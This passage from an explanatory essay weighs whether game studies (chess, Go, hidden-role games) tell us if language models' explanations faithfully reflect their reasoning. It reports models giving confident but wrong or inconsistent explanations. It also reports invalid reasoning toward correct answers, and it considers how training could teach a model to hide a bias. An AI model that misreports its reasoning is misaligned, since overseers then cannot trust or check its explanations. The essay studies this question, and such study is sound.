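Several of the game models also had narrow training. Ryd's models, for example, practised answering without any explanation. Developers train general-purpose assistants on a much wider range of tasks, including many that call for explanations, so the game results may overstate how common a sharp split between choosing and explaining is in these assistants.

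Models' stated reasons could be less faithful in open-ended tasks than in games, because models may have more incentive to mislead. A model has nothing obvious to gain by hiding why it played Rd8, so bad explanations in chess are probably unintentional. In other tasks, training could teach a model to leave something out, for example if people rate its answers lower when it admits to a bias. Mayne and colleagues found little sign of this in their income questions. Misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did, which suggests that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used complicated factors. However, the researchers gave the models no clear incentive to mislead, and they say it is unknown how faithfulness in such harmless settings relates to faithfulness in hostile ones.

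Games with hidden roles would not fully close this gap. In The Chameleon, a model has a reason to deceive the other players but not a researcher who reads its private reasoning afterwards.

### Does failure in a game count against explanations elsewhere?

Someone who distrusts models' explanations could argue that the differences between games and open-ended tasks make the game results more worrying. True explanations are unusually easy to give in chess, and false ones are easy to detect, so developers could train against them. If models' fluent explanations are unreliable even in chess, readers have little reason to trust them in fields where nobody can check them.

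This argument is convincing about fluency, but some game failures support it much better than others. Many come from models that could barely read the board. Ananthula and Kumarappan asked OpenAI's o4-mini to comment on a Go position with only four stones, and it gave the wrong coordinates or colour for every stone it mentioned while writing confidently about corners and influence. This shows how easily a model can produce expert vocabulary without understanding the position. It is weaker evidence about the same model's reasons for preferring one cover letter to another, because language models are best at reading ordinary English.

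Failures by competent models are better evidence that game results hold in open-ended tasks. LoGos usually chose good moves but often explained them badly. The best-move chess model became better at describing the board even as its reasoning became less consistent with its play. Outside games, models working on Putnam problems reached the right answer through invalid steps that they could recognise when asked. In all three cases, ability at the task did not guarantee a sound explanation, so a model's skill at medicine or law would not guarantee one either.

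The argument doesn't establish that most explanations outside games are unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues' results are good evidence against dismissing them altogether, because people would often predict a model's behaviour less well if they ignored its explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that, for now, readers can reasonably doubt an answer when its written reasoning has a visible flaw, but that finding no flaw is weak evidence that the answer is right.

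Success in games would also be less informative about open-ended tasks than failure. Developers who trained a model to explain its chess moves faithfully would probably use an engine to check every line and a probe to check the board position encoded in the model. A model trained this way might still explain its legal advice unfaithfully, because developers have no comparable engine for law.
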